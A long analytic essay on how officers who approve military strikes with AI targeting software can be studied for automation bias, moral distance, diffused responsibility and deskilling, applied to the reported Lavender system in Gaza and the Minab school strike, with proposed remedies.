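The formula for d′ assumes that an officer's impressions of permissible and wrongful strikes follow normal curves with the same spread. If they don't, a shift in her threshold alone can change d′ and look like lost discrimination. This happened in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, where airport screeners had a lower d′ after researchers told them to report suspicious bags more readily. An alternative measure that allows for unequal spreads did not change significantly.

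In that study, the researchers assumed a ratio of 0.6 between the two spreads. At that ratio, if officers changed only their threshold and came to approve 19% of wrongful strikes, they would approve about 94% of permissible ones, and their d′ would fall from 2.56 to 2.40. That drop is much smaller than the fall to 1.76 in pattern B, but it could be mistaken for a small loss of skill.

Officers should rate each strike as well as answer yes or no, because yes-or-no answers alone are not enough to test the assumption. The scale could run from 1 (certainly refuse) to 6 (certainly approve). The investigators can then work out how officers would have decided with a stricter or laxer threshold, and compare discrimination across the whole range of thresholds.

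The formulas also fail if an officer makes no mistakes of one kind, because z of 0% is minus infinity. Even if every officer had a true wrongful-approval rate of 10%, about one in eight would approve none of 20 wrongful strikes. A common correction adds half an approval to the officer's count and one to the number of files, so that 0 out of 20 becomes 0.5 out of 21, or 2.4%. Stanislaw and Todorov note that advocates of this correction apply it to everyone, including people whose rates are not 0% or 100%.

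### Why lost concern can look like a laxer threshold

Suppose an officer used to refuse to destroy a command post if the strike would probably kill three civilians, and now refuses only if it would probably kill ten. She still knows which strikes are worse, so her d′ may be unchanged. But she gives civilian deaths less weight, so she approves more strikes of both kinds. This is pattern A, although the change is in her moral concern.

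She may also have learned the laxer threshold from the software. In the mine-detection experiment, Knocton and colleagues used two versions of an automated aid that were equally good at telling mines from other objects. One raised false alarms on 12% of the images without mines and the other on 24%. People who had not been told about the difference reported mines more readily with the second version, while those who knew about it kept roughly the same threshold with both. The experiment did not test moral judgment, but officers could similarly become more willing to approve strikes by using software that recommends too many.

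To tell these explanations apart, investigators could include wrongful strikes that would put no civilians at risk, such as an attack on enemy soldiers who have surrendered in an isolated trench, or on an empty museum the enemy isn't using. An officer who has only stopped caring about civilians should judge these as well as before. If she approves more of them too, her threshold for approving strikes in general has probably become laxer.

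Pattern A doesn't rule out a loss of moral skill either. Part of that skill is knowing how much harm is too much, and an officer could lose this part while still ranking strikes correctly. Investigators could check for this as they would for learned errors, by reminding her of the standard and testing her again.

### How the problems can feed one another

At the start of the study, wrong advice added 20 percentage points to the wrongful-approval rate. After a year, it added more for the officers who had used the software.

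| After twelve months | Used the software | Worked by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful approvals, unaided | 19% | 11% |
| Wrongful approvals with wrong advice | 45% | 31% |
| Added by wrong advice | 26 points | 20 points |

One explanation is that officers whose judgment has weakened also defer more. Knocton and colleagues describe earlier research in which people tended to leave a task to automation when they trusted the automation more than themselves. An officer who has become less sure of her judgments may rely more on the software, even if she trusts it no more than before.

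But greater deference isn't needed to explain these numbers. In z units, wrong advice raised the approval rate by 0.76 at the start. After a year, it raised the rate by 0.75 among officers who had used the software and 0.73 among the others, so on this scale its influence barely changed. More of the weaker judges' correct refusals are close calls, so the same influence overturns more of them.

When people's moral judgment has weakened, more wrongful strikes go ahead, whether or not those people also defer more to the software. If they defer no more than before, restoring their skill should remove the extra errors. If they have come to rely more on the software, they may keep doing so after their skill returns.

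The investigators could learn more about how officers respond to advice by applying the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) to a before-and-after test on some of the files. The model treats advice-taking as a detection task, in which accepting correct advice is a hit and accepting wrong advice is a false alarm. An officer who has become more willing to accept advice will accept more correct and more wrong advice, while one who has become worse at recognizing bad advice will accept only more wrong advice. Weaker judgment would hardly justify greater deference here, because even an officer who is right only 81% of the time should be right in about three in four of her disagreements with software that is right 60% of the time.

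Deference may also cause deskilling, as Ringquist and Thompson suggest. The investigators could test this by drawing lots again within the software group and giving half of the officers a version that hides its recommendation until they have recorded their own judgment. If those officers kept more of their skill than the rest, lack of practice would be a likely cause of the loss. Checking whether the officers who followed the most bad advice at the start lost the most skill by the end would be less convincing, because those officers might have put in less effort all along.

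Distance and shared responsibility could contribute in the same way. An officer who cares less about the people in a file, or thinks the decision belongs partly to her colleagues, may read the file less carefully. After a year of this, she has had less practice at noticing what matters.

The problems may also make one another worse when they occur together. In a real headquarters, an officer may get wrong advice about people she sees as symbols while three colleagues sign alongside her. The study should therefore include a condition that combines all three. Adding the separate effects to the 10% starting rate gives 40%, but adding them in z units gives 49%, and both sums assume that no problem makes another worse. A result of 45% would therefore be hard to interpret, but 60% would be good evidence that the problems reinforce one another.

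### How many officers the study needs

Suppose the investigators want an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 19% and 11%, using the usual two-sided test at the 5% level. If every decision were independent, the number they would need in each group is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.19 × 0.81 + 0.11 × 0.89) ÷ 0.08² ≈ 310

That would mean 310 officers in each group, each judging one wrongful strike. It is easier to recruit fewer officers and have each judge 20 wrongful strikes. But a careful officer tends to be careful throughout, so 20 answers from one person provide less information than 20 answers from different people. If answers from the same officer correlate at 0.1, the investigators need 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many decisions. That is about 900 per group, or 45 officers who each judge 20 wrongful strikes alongside 20 permissible ones.

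A correlation of 0.2 would raise the number needed to about 75 officers per group. Giving each officer more files would lower the number, but only to a limit. With a correlation of 0.1 and 40 wrongful strikes each, the study would still need 38 officers per group, and no number of files would bring this below 31. The investigators should also allow for dropout. If a fifth of the officers leave during the year, each group must start with 57 to finish with 45.

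The Belgian pilot's researchers calculated that they needed only 28 participants, partly because each cadet worked with all three levels of help. The invented study has the same advantage in measuring immediate effects, because all 90 officers judge files in every condition at the start. This gives 1,800 decisions about wrongful strikes per condition. Detecting the smallest effect, the 4 points from symbols, would take about 1,030 independent decisions per condition. But an officer can't spend the same year both with and without the software, so measuring the lasting effect requires comparing different officers.

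Even a study of this size gives only a rough answer. If the measured difference were exactly eight points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about two to 14. The study would also be too small to show that wrong advice adds more for one group than for the other. To detect a difference between 26 and 20 points, the investigators would need about 1,550 independent decisions for each of the four rates used to calculate it, five times as many as for the main comparison.

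### What the study cannot settle

The study cannot determine who deserves blame for a strike. The investigators gave every officer the authority, evidence and time to refuse, so each can fairly be held responsible for her decisions in the exercise. In a real headquarters, an officer may have lacked any of these, and the records test would have to show whether she had them.

The study also cannot measure how well officers judge borderline strikes, because the investigators used only cases on which the experts agree. The experts can also all be wrong. Suppose one in 20 of the strikes that the panel would refuse is actually permissible, and officers approve 90% of those. Officers who wrongly approve 10% of impermissible strikes would then appear to approve 14%. The error would affect both groups, so the difference between them would change little, but the investigators could not trust the rate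 for either group.

Half of the strikes in the study are wrongful, which is probably a much larger share than officers see at work. People adjust their threshold to what they expect. In *Acute threat enhances perceptual sensitivity without affecting the decision criterion*, people reported targets more readily when targets were frequent (c averaged about 0.2) than when they were rare (about 0.5). An officer who has approved 50 sound nominations in a row may likewise approve the next one more readily than she would in the study.

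Combat could change the results in ways that are hard to predict. In the same experiment, the threat of an electric shock slightly improved discrimination, from a d′ of 1.55 to 1.66, and did not significantly change the threshold. The threat did not significantly affect either measure among the soldiers in the camouflage experiment. Cantelon and colleagues cite earlier research in which the threat of a shock made people more ready to shoot at both friends and enemies. They doubt that their own procedure caused much stress, since the soldiers reported little anxiety. The investigators therefore can't adjust their results for combat by adding a fixed number of points. The eight-point difference might disappear if fear made both groups judge equally badly, or grow if officers whose skill had weakened coped worse under fire.

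## Applying the tests to real strikes: Gaza and Minab

An inquiry into a real strike has to work backwards from logs, orders and people's memories, because it can't randomly choose who gets the software or plant wrong recommendations. Outsiders rarely get even that evidence. Most of what the public knows about AI targeting comes from journalists citing anonymous sources. That is true of both cases here, Israel's reported use of a system called Lavender in Gaza and the American strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab.

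### Claims and denials about Lavender

The main allegations come from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call. According to Abraham's unnamed sources, the Lavender system marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt its lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why it had chosen someone or examine the raw intelligence. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, only to confirm that the target was male. Officers did this knowing that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

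Abraham shared the sources' accounts with the Guardian, which published further quotations. *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, Arab News' summary of the Guardian's report, quotes one officer who claims to have added nothing as a human "apart from being a stamp of approval". Others say that superiors constantly demanded more targets. They also say that before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, several people would discuss an individual target and a legal adviser would sign off on it.

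The Israeli military (IDF) denies much of this. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), it says that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It says its information systems are tools for analysts, who have orders to verify independently that each target is lawful. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF adds that it strikes only military targets and follows the rules on proportionality and precautions.

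These accounts contradict each other less than they seem to, and Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) calls them partly consistent. The military's statement about independent checks describes what analysts are supposed to do, and an officer could nominally comply by looking at an entry for 20 seconds. The accounts directly conflict over whether the system predicts who is a militant or is, as the military puts it, "simply a database". *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the military's systems.

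Many later articles repeat the 20-second figure but add little evidence, because they rely on the same few witnesses, whom Fortune (2024) said it could not verify. In Abraham's article, one source gives the figure and is describing only their own practice. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* later attributes it to "intelligence officers" in the plural. An inquiry should treat it as one person's estimate until it has seen the timestamps.

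### Why twenty seconds fits so many explanations

Even if the estimate is right and typical, Lavender's reported accuracy check counts against the obvious diagnosis of automation bias. Ynetnews reports that an intelligence unit checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions and concluded that the system was 90% accurate, after which the army approved its extensive use. If that figure is correct, an officer who believes that the system is wrong one time in ten is giving its output the right weight. If she still approves every man on the list, she or her superiors have accepted that one in ten will be the wrong person, which may be a terrible decision but isn't a mistake about the system's reliability.

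It would be automation bias if the system were less accurate than she had good reason to think, or if she overlooked signs in a file that it had the wrong man. The first is quite possible, since Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used in Gaza, including Lavender, rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. The 90% figure also measures only whether the people marked were militants, not who else was in the house.

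Time pressure and permissive orders would also produce fast approvals, and the witnesses describe both. Rough arithmetic suggests that orders mattered more than workload. One source said that Lavender generated 37,000 potential targets at its peak. Reviewing them all would take about 206 working hours at 20 seconds each, or about 3,100 hours at five minutes each, which 15 officers working 40-hour weeks could complete in about five weeks. Unless the army was very short of qualified reviewers, the number of names alone did not require 20-second reviews.

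Felt diffusion and moral distance are harder to separate. One officer told the Guardian that everyone there had lost people on 7 October, and added, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." An investigator would have to ask whether the machine made it easier to believe the target was the right man, to feel nothing for him, or to think of his death as the machine's doing.

If the change in procedure meant that fewer colleagues shared each decision, officers might have felt less diffusion of responsibility, unless they felt they shared it with the machine instead. Dropping the legal adviser removed someone who could have said no, so wrongful approvals could have increased even if no officer's attitudes or abilities had changed.

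Moral deskilling fits the timing worst. The reported approvals date from the early stages of the war, when officers had probably not used that system long enough to lose their skill through lack of practice. Some may have lost it earlier, since Israel had used military AI before. However, the officers who called themselves rubber stamps evidently saw something wrong with what they were doing, at least afterwards, though colleagues who saw nothing wrong had less reason to speak to a journalist.

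### The record that would decide between them

The most useful missing record is how often reviewers rejected correct nominations and how often they rejected incorrect ones. The overall rejection rate is not enough. If the system nominates 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and reviewers reject 50, the 5% rejection rate doesn't show how many of those 50 were wrongly nominated.

| | Wrong nominations rejected (out of 100) | Correct nominations rejected (out of 900) |
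|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewers | 45 | 5 |
| Reviewers who reject at random | 5 | 45 |

In both cases, the army could truthfully report that people overruled the machine 50 times. But the second group rejected 5% of the wrong nominations and 5% of the correct ones, so its review was no better than rejecting nominations at random. To find this out, investigators need to know whether the nominations were correct, both for the people reviewers approved and for those they rejected. Armies have little reason to follow up on the people who were rejected.

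If the review did fail, investigators would still have to find out why. They can't experiment on past strikes, but a long log will contain some natural variation, such as quiet nights and changes in the rules. They can also ask the same reviewers to assess old files again.

| Suspected cause | When wrongful approvals should fall |
|---|---|
| Automation bias | When reviewers judge the same files without seeing the system's recommendation |
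| Time pressure | When the queue is short, even with the recommendation showing |
| Permissive orders | As soon as a commander tightens the rules |
| Felt diffusion | When one reviewer decides alone with the same evidence |
| Moral distance | When reviewers see the faces of the people at risk but learn no new facts |
| Lost moral skill | After practice and correction, and little before then |

Reviewers may do better on a quiet night for more than one reason, since a reviewer with more time may also feel more responsible. So investigators should look for several comparisons that support the same explanation.

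### What officials say about Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Some other counts are higher. The article carries Bloomberg's interviews with unnamed officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon investigation. They describe roughly this sequence:

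1. Years earlier, US intelligence had identified the site as part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017, satellite images showed walls and entrances that separated the school from the base, and an image from 2018 showed a soccer pitch and play markings.
2. An analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main database that informs targeting.
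3. In February 2026, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff put the school into Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and planning strikes, as a military site. It emerged as a recommended target for the first day.
4. Staff at US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the attack, used Maven to do in minutes much of the work on target lists that had once taken hours. Some expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.
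5. Nobody from the civilian harm mitigation team reviewed the site. The Pentagon had cut Centcom's team from ten people to one, and planners had decided not to involve the group.

The US government has not confirmed this account. In September 2026, Arab News reported that the government had not disclosed whether the strike involved AI. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, has confirmed only that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" in the war, and says humans will always make the final decisions about what to shoot. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials intended to withhold the investigation's findings until after the midterms. The report was still unpublished in late November, according to Wattan News Agency's *أسرار حرب إيران.. ماذا يخفي البنتاغون عن العالم؟*, an Arabic summary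 of an article in The Atlantic.

The evidence that the target data were outdated is stronger than the evidence that AI played a part. In March, ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that Centcom had derived the target's coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data. ARY News also wrote that the Pentagon had accepted responsibility, but later reports say it has not done so publicly. The claim that staff relied too much on Maven comes from Bloomberg's sources, and other newspapers that make the claim are repeating Bloomberg. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) says that Maven helped generate and prioritize targets during the war. This makes it more likely that Maven was used at Minab but does not prove it.

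Witnesses told Congress at a hearing on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Cooper and the witnesses could both be right, since a person can make the final decision without the time or evidence to make it well.

### How the facts would change the diagnosis

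If Centcom's staff chose the school without help from AI, we can't learn anything about AI and automation bias from the strike. Armies have made similar mistakes with older tools. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the US government blamed maps and databases that did not show the embassy's new location. Someone who relies on an old database entry is trusting the people who were supposed to update it, and she could make the same mistake with a card index.

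If Bloomberg's sources are right about Maven, some staff may have made an omission error by relying on the software to flag old intelligence. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that re-reviews the intelligence behind a target, according to a person familiar with the matter. So staff had apparently relied on a check that Maven did not yet perform, or at least not in that form. If an instructor had told them that Maven did this, they had bad information about the system, and correcting it might be enough. If they simply assumed it because Maven had worked well before, automation bias is a better description. Bloomberg's reporters write that it is not clear why staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence.

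It also matters what the people approving the target could see. The US government had evidence that the site had changed, but the analyst's note was in a separate system. An officer who looked only at the main record may have seen nothing wrong, though she may still have had time to ask how old the record was or look at a recent satellite image. United Nations investigators concluded that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that they found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The White House dismissed their report. The finding about verification concerns what the United States should have done, so it doesn't show which person had the evidence and ignored it.

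The published facts provide little evidence about whether moral distance played a part. If staff thought the building was a naval headquarters, their approval doesn't show that they cared too little about schoolchildren. The decision to leave the civilian harm team out of the planning is better evidence of weak concern, but it is evidence about the people who designed the process.

Diffusion of felt responsibility is plausible here because analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally all handle a target, and each could assume that someone else had checked the date of the intelligence. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, told Arab News that AI will not change who is responsible for mistakes but will obscure people's sense of their own responsibility. Her prediction is about such systems in general, and no published account describes how responsible the people who approved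 this target felt.

A responsibility gap seems less likely. Identifiable people set the pace, cut the review team and left the analyst's note where targeting staff would not find it, although the inquiry would have to establish what each knew. If it blamed only the last officer to approve the target, she could become a moral crumple zone, while blaming Maven alone could let everyone involved avoid responsibility.

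### Why neither case can establish deskilling

The evidence for each case covers a single period, and nobody has published a measure of how well the same people judged before they had the software. The reports do compare procedures. Israeli officers recall earlier, longer discussions with a lawyer present, and Centcom's staff once took hours over lists that later took minutes. But the time officers took doesn't show how skilled they were, since even a good officer may judge badly in 20 seconds and having two hours may not help a poor one.

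Even a baseline for Minab would have to cover more than one target. Suppose 20 of the first 1,000 targets had outdated entries. If staff caught 19 of them, the school was the one they missed in a process that usually worked. If they caught none, the checking had failed badly, but haste could still be the cause. Investigators would need to know how many outdated entries the same staff caught when they built lists by hand. They could then run a removal test on those staff.

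The cuts to the civilian harm team come closer to a loss of moral skill, though in the institution rather than in any officer. Centcom lost most of the people whose job was to ask who lived, worked or studied near a target. By the definition used here, that counts as deskilling only if machines or procedures took over their work. If Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the teams for other reasons, Centcom lost skill through staff cuts rather than deskilling. According to Bloomberg, it is also unclear whether a review by the team would have raised questions about the school.

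### What an inquiry should request

An inquiry should first ask whether AI had any part in the strike, though it may not get an answer. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) reports that the Pentagon said it could not determine whether it had used AI in strikes in Iraq in 2024 that killed civilians. Hehir is arguing for binding rules on AI weapons, but if the account is right, some of the records below may not exist. Investigators should ask for them early and order everyone involved to preserve what they have.

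- Logs of advice and overrides. These should cover every nomination, including those that reviewers rejected, with the version of the software, what it recommended and what the reviewer did. An inquiry that looks only at strikes that went ahead will find no refusals.
- The time spent on each decision, together with the length of the queue and any deadline. A file that stayed open for ten minutes may have had a reviewer's attention for only one, so investigators should also ask for a record of which documents she opened.
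- What reviewers saw. The inquiry needs the actual screens or a faithful reconstruction, including the date of each image and report. It should separately list what the organization knew but did not show them.
- The approval chain, with each person's orders and power to refuse. Investigators should ask what happened to people who had refused earlier targets, and interview everyone separately about how responsible they felt.
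- The software's record of errors and what reviewers had been told about it. Without this, nobody can say how much weight its recommendations deserved.
- Earlier performance without the system, by the same people if possible. Old target files may show what they noticed and refused before the software arrived. If the army has no such files, investigators can test comparable officers who still work by hand.

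Investigators should study a random sample of decisions from the same period as well as the strike that caused the inquiry. Experts who judge the files should see only what the reviewer could have seen at the time. They should not know which strikes killed civilians, because a warning that looks obvious afterwards may have been one of dozens in the file.

Investigators should take the most care with the earlier files, because officers may have made those decisions under stricter rules, in a quieter war or with a lawyer beside them. Any of these could make their old judgment look better than it was. Investigators should compare decisions made under similar rules and, where they can, add a removal test. If the officers do as well as before, investigators can rule out a large loss of skill and look more closely at the orders, the deadlines and the screens.

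## Choosing a remedy and checking that it worked

Once investigators know why a unit approves strikes it should refuse, its commander has to choose a remedy. Researchers have tried several remedies for automation bias in controlled experiments, but only a few for moral distance and almost none for lost moral skill. Hardly any of their participants worked in targeting. Any remedy the commander chooses is therefore a trial, and he should decide in advance what he expects it to change.

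### Automation bias: judging first

The simplest remedy is to hide the software's recommendation until the officer has recorded her own judgment, so that she can compare the two. If she sees the recommendation first, she may only look for reasons to agree.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea and two related ones on 199 people who used a simulated AI to choose healthier ingredients for meals. One design asked people for their own answer first, another made them wait for the AI's answer, and a third showed it only on request. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when they simply saw the suggestion with an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. Many officers who need such a feature would probably switch it off if their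 army let them.

Judging first may also make people distrust good advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. The extra step did not slow them down, which would matter in a busy headquarters.

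A remedy has worked if the officer follows wrong advice less often but still accepts right advice about as often as before. It is not enough for her to trust the software less overall. The officer in the earlier example is right about 70 files in 100 on her own and would get 90 right by always accepting her software's answer. If the remedy makes her insist on her own answer in a random half of the 34 cases where they disagree, she makes three or four fewer commission errors but rejects 13 or 14 correct recommendations, and gets only 80 right.

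### Automation bias: prompts, errors and accountability

Jovchevski and colleagues propose adding "epistemic friction", meaning features that interrupt easy agreement with a machine. They discuss two such features, reflection machines and defeaters. A reflection machine prompts the user to examine her reasons instead of giving her an answer. For example, a targeting system could prompt the officer to consider what would make this strike wrong. In the theory of knowledge, a defeater is information that undermines a belief, either by suggesting that it is false or by casting doubt on its source. The system could provide one by warning the officer that its entry on the house is two years old.

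Both tools are plausible, but each could fail in a predictable way. An officer who has to answer the same question 50 times a day will soon have a stock reply. And if the system shows a warning only when it finds conflicting evidence, officers may assume that a file without a warning is sound. The warnings would then reduce commission errors but add omission errors, so a trial has to count both. It should also include files with problems that the system misses.

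Where the evidence appears may matter as much as any prompt. Jovchevski and colleagues recount that, in early work by Skitka and others, belief in the authority of computers strongly predicted whether people followed wrong recommendations when the contrary information was easy to see. Attention and effort mattered more when that information was harder to obtain. Telling officers that the software is fallible should therefore help most if the report about the family is already on the main screen. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which found more bias when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports analysis. A commander could ask for software that displays information about a building without recommending a strike.

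Training can include cases where the machine fails. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced some of the aid's rare failures during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly. Because the study was so small, it is better evidence about checking than about the errors that checking should prevent. The failures that officers see in training should match the software's real ones in kind and number, since an instructor who shows them only failures will teach them to ignore a good system.

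Accountability can also reduce automation bias, depending on what people have to account for. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found less of it among students who had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The evidence is weaker for professionals, since Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they made airline pilots accountable in a simulator. Pilots who said they already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

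Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on accountability in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*. They concluded that it is most likely to make people think carefully if they know beforehand that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and reasoning, and whose opinion they don't know. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to say it. An officer whose commander wants 50 approvals a day knows what he wants to hear, so she would do better to explain a random sample of her decisions, including refusals, to a reviewer with no stake in how many she approves.

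### Moral distance: fuller views and news of what happened

If an officer gives people too little weight because she sees them as rows in a table, the obvious remedy is to show her more about them, such as recent video of the house, photographs, names and ages where the army knows them, or a short description of how the household spends its day. She would also get feedback on what happened afterwards, including who died.

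Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the early 1960s suggest that closeness can have a large effect. An experimenter told volunteers to give a man what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. In versions with 40 participants each, about 65% went to the maximum when the man was in another room, 40% when he was in the same room, and 30% when they had to hold his hand on the shock plate. But a photograph creates much less closeness than a person in the room, so a commander shouldn't expect it to have the same effect.

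The best-known test of photographs comes from radiology. In 2008, Yehonatan Turner and colleagues reported at a conference that they had attached patients' photographs to 318 CT scans. Three months later, they showed the same radiologists 81 of the scans on which they had reported something unexpected, this time without the photographs. The radiologists missed about 80% of those findings. That figure is misleading as a measure of the photographs' effect, because Turner and colleagues chose only scans on which the first reading had found something, so the second could only match it or do worse. A fair test would have shown half of the scans again with their photographs.

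A similar trial in a targeting unit should check what kind of strike officers refuse more often. If the remedy works, they will approve fewer wrongful strikes that endanger civilians, and their judgments of other files will stay about the same. If they refuse every strike whose file shows a face, they have become more reluctant to approve strikes, which the commander may or may not want. Faces can also distort judgment, because an officer may feel more for a smiling child than for an old man whose life is equally at risk. The army often has no photograph of the people in a house, so officers must not learn to assume that a house is empty because its file shows no faces.

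The main drawback is distress. Drone crews already watch people closely for days, and some crew members suffer for it. An officer who learns the names of everyone who died in her strikes may become more careful, or she may become numb, fall ill or leave. Investigators should therefore measure distress before and after the change, and keep following those who leave. Some regret after killing a family is appropriate, so investigators should not treat all distress as a sign of failure. Commanders should make sure that officers have help with it and enough time away from the work.

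Feedback has to cover the decision as well as its result. If an officer hears only about deaths, she may blame herself for a strike that the information supported and feel satisfied about a reckless one that happened to kill nobody. A reviewer could go through the file with her to show what she could have known at the time.

### Responsibility: a name, a real choice and a record

An army can make officers feel responsible by naming one person for each strike, giving her the power to refuse it and telling her so. It also needs logs of what everyone knew and did, and commanders who answer for the orders and deadlines they set, to prevent a responsibility gap. These remedies overlap, but each can succeed without the other. For example, an officer may feel fully responsible for a strike she had no time to examine.

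Evidence on signatures is poor. The best-known study, from 2012, reported that people filled in forms more honestly when they signed at the top than at the bottom. The original researchers and others failed to reproduce the result in 2020, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 over evidence that some of the data were fabricated. A signature may still make people think more carefully, but a commander should not assume that it does.

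The power to refuse a strike probably matters more than the signature. If an officer's refusals are always overruled, she is in much the same position as the people in the shock experiments who only passed on orders, and she may feel as little responsibility as they did. A commander could require anyone who overrules a refusal to sign for the strike and record a reason. This would make the person who decided on the strike responsible for it, and would give any later inquiry a count of overruled refusals.

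If the remedy works, officers should tell investigators they feel more responsible, and the gap between what they approve alone and what they approve with colleagues should shrink. A larger share of recorded approvals should also come from people who had the authority, evidence and time to refuse. If 95% of approvals were signed before the change and 100% are signed afterwards, but the share that meets all three conditions stays at 30%, the change has improved only the unit's paperwork.

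Nobody seems to have tested whether the threat of command liability makes commanders more careful about targeting software. In principle, it gives them a reason to find out how often the software is wrong. But it could also give them a reason to avoid finding out, since a commander who never sees the error figures can say he did not know. An army can remove that excuse by sending him the figures every month and recording that he received them.

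### Moral deskilling: practice, correction and reserved decisions

If officers are losing moral skill because the software does the work, they need to do some of the work themselves. A unit could have each officer judge a share of files without the software, rotate staff between a team that uses it and one that doesn't, or pair newcomers with experienced officers who discuss their decisions with them. Pairing is the most urgent because, on Vallor's account, people learn by being corrected by those who already have the skill, and an army that waits until its last officers trained without the software retire will have nobody left to teach it.

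No trial has yet shown that such practice preserves or restores moral skill after automation. The closest military evidence is about ethics training in general. In *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011) assessed a programme for a US infantry brigade in Iraq. Soldiers watched film clips and discussed them with their own leaders about halfway through a 15-month deployment. The researchers compared anonymous surveys of 397 soldiers before the training and 421 three months after it.

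| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reported damaging private property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Would report a unit member for mistreating a non-combatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |

These are impressively large changes for an army to achieve in the middle of a war. But the two surveys covered different samples of soldiers, and there was no untrained brigade for comparison. The amount of combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct, so a few months with less combat could explain part of the improvement. Soldiers who had just been trained also knew what their leaders wanted to hear, even if the survey was anonymous.

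The researchers also did not study whether machines had taken over any of these soldiers' decisions, so the programme did not test whether automation erodes moral skill. They asked about conduct and willingness to report, not about how well soldiers notice a moral problem. Their results suggest that leaders can, within months, influence how troops treat civilians, but are not evidence that discussing film clips would help an officer find the report about the family.

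To help with that, practice probably has to be unpredictable. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The effectiveness of airline pilot training for abnormal events*, gave 18 airline pilots emergencies that they rehearse regularly. The pilots responded well when the emergencies came as they did in training, but when the same emergencies came as a surprise, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely. They had practised responding to the emergencies more than recognising them. An ethics exercise would have the same weakness if everyone knew that there was a moral problem to find.

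Vallor thinks reserving some decisions for people may be the best option. She would limit automated methods to situations where human judgment is consistently and gravely inadequate, and keep "robust opportunities elsewhere" for soldiers to decide. Intercepting a salvo of missiles is a good candidate for automation, since nobody can do it fast enough by hand. The rule is harder to apply to target selection, where officers might be somewhat worse than software without being gravely inadequate. The army then has to decide how many mistakes it will accept to keep its people competent.

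She also suggests using AI to improve soldiers' moral skill. It could point out morally important features of the battlefield, or show soldiers how well their patterns of decisions meet their profession's standards. The second suggestion seems safer, because an officer who always gets a list of those features may stop looking for them. If she is told at the end of the month that she missed four out of five clinics, she still has to get better at spotting them herself.

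If practice works, officers who work without the software should get better at telling permissible strikes from wrongful ones (a higher d′), not just refuse more strikes of every kind. Newcomers should catch up with earlier newcomers who trained by hand. The improvement should still be there some months after the course.

### Whether simulators carry enough moral weight

Simulators let officers practise without killing anyone, but Vallor finds it "highly questionable" that wargames or virtual reality have the richness and moral gravity to produce genuine virtue. An officer who knows that nobody will die may treat the exercise as a puzzle.

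However, people can take a simulated victim seriously. Slater and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, had 34 people give shocks to a computer-generated woman who they knew was not real. Those who could see and hear her tended to react as if she were real, both physically and in their behaviour. Six of those 23 stopped before the last shock, while all 11 who communicated with her only by text gave every shock. The groups were small, and being upset by a virtual woman isn't the same as learning to treat real people better.

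A stronger reply to Vallor is that how much gravity training needs depends on the job and the skill. An infantry soldier's simulator leaves out the heat, the fear and the wounded, but an officer who judges targets from a screen can practise on the same screen, with old files that look identical to new ones. To learn to notice a report on the fourth page of a file, she needs realistic files and honest correction more than the feeling that lives depend on her. However, an exercise may teach her little about refusing an impatient commander unless the person playing the commander can affect her career.

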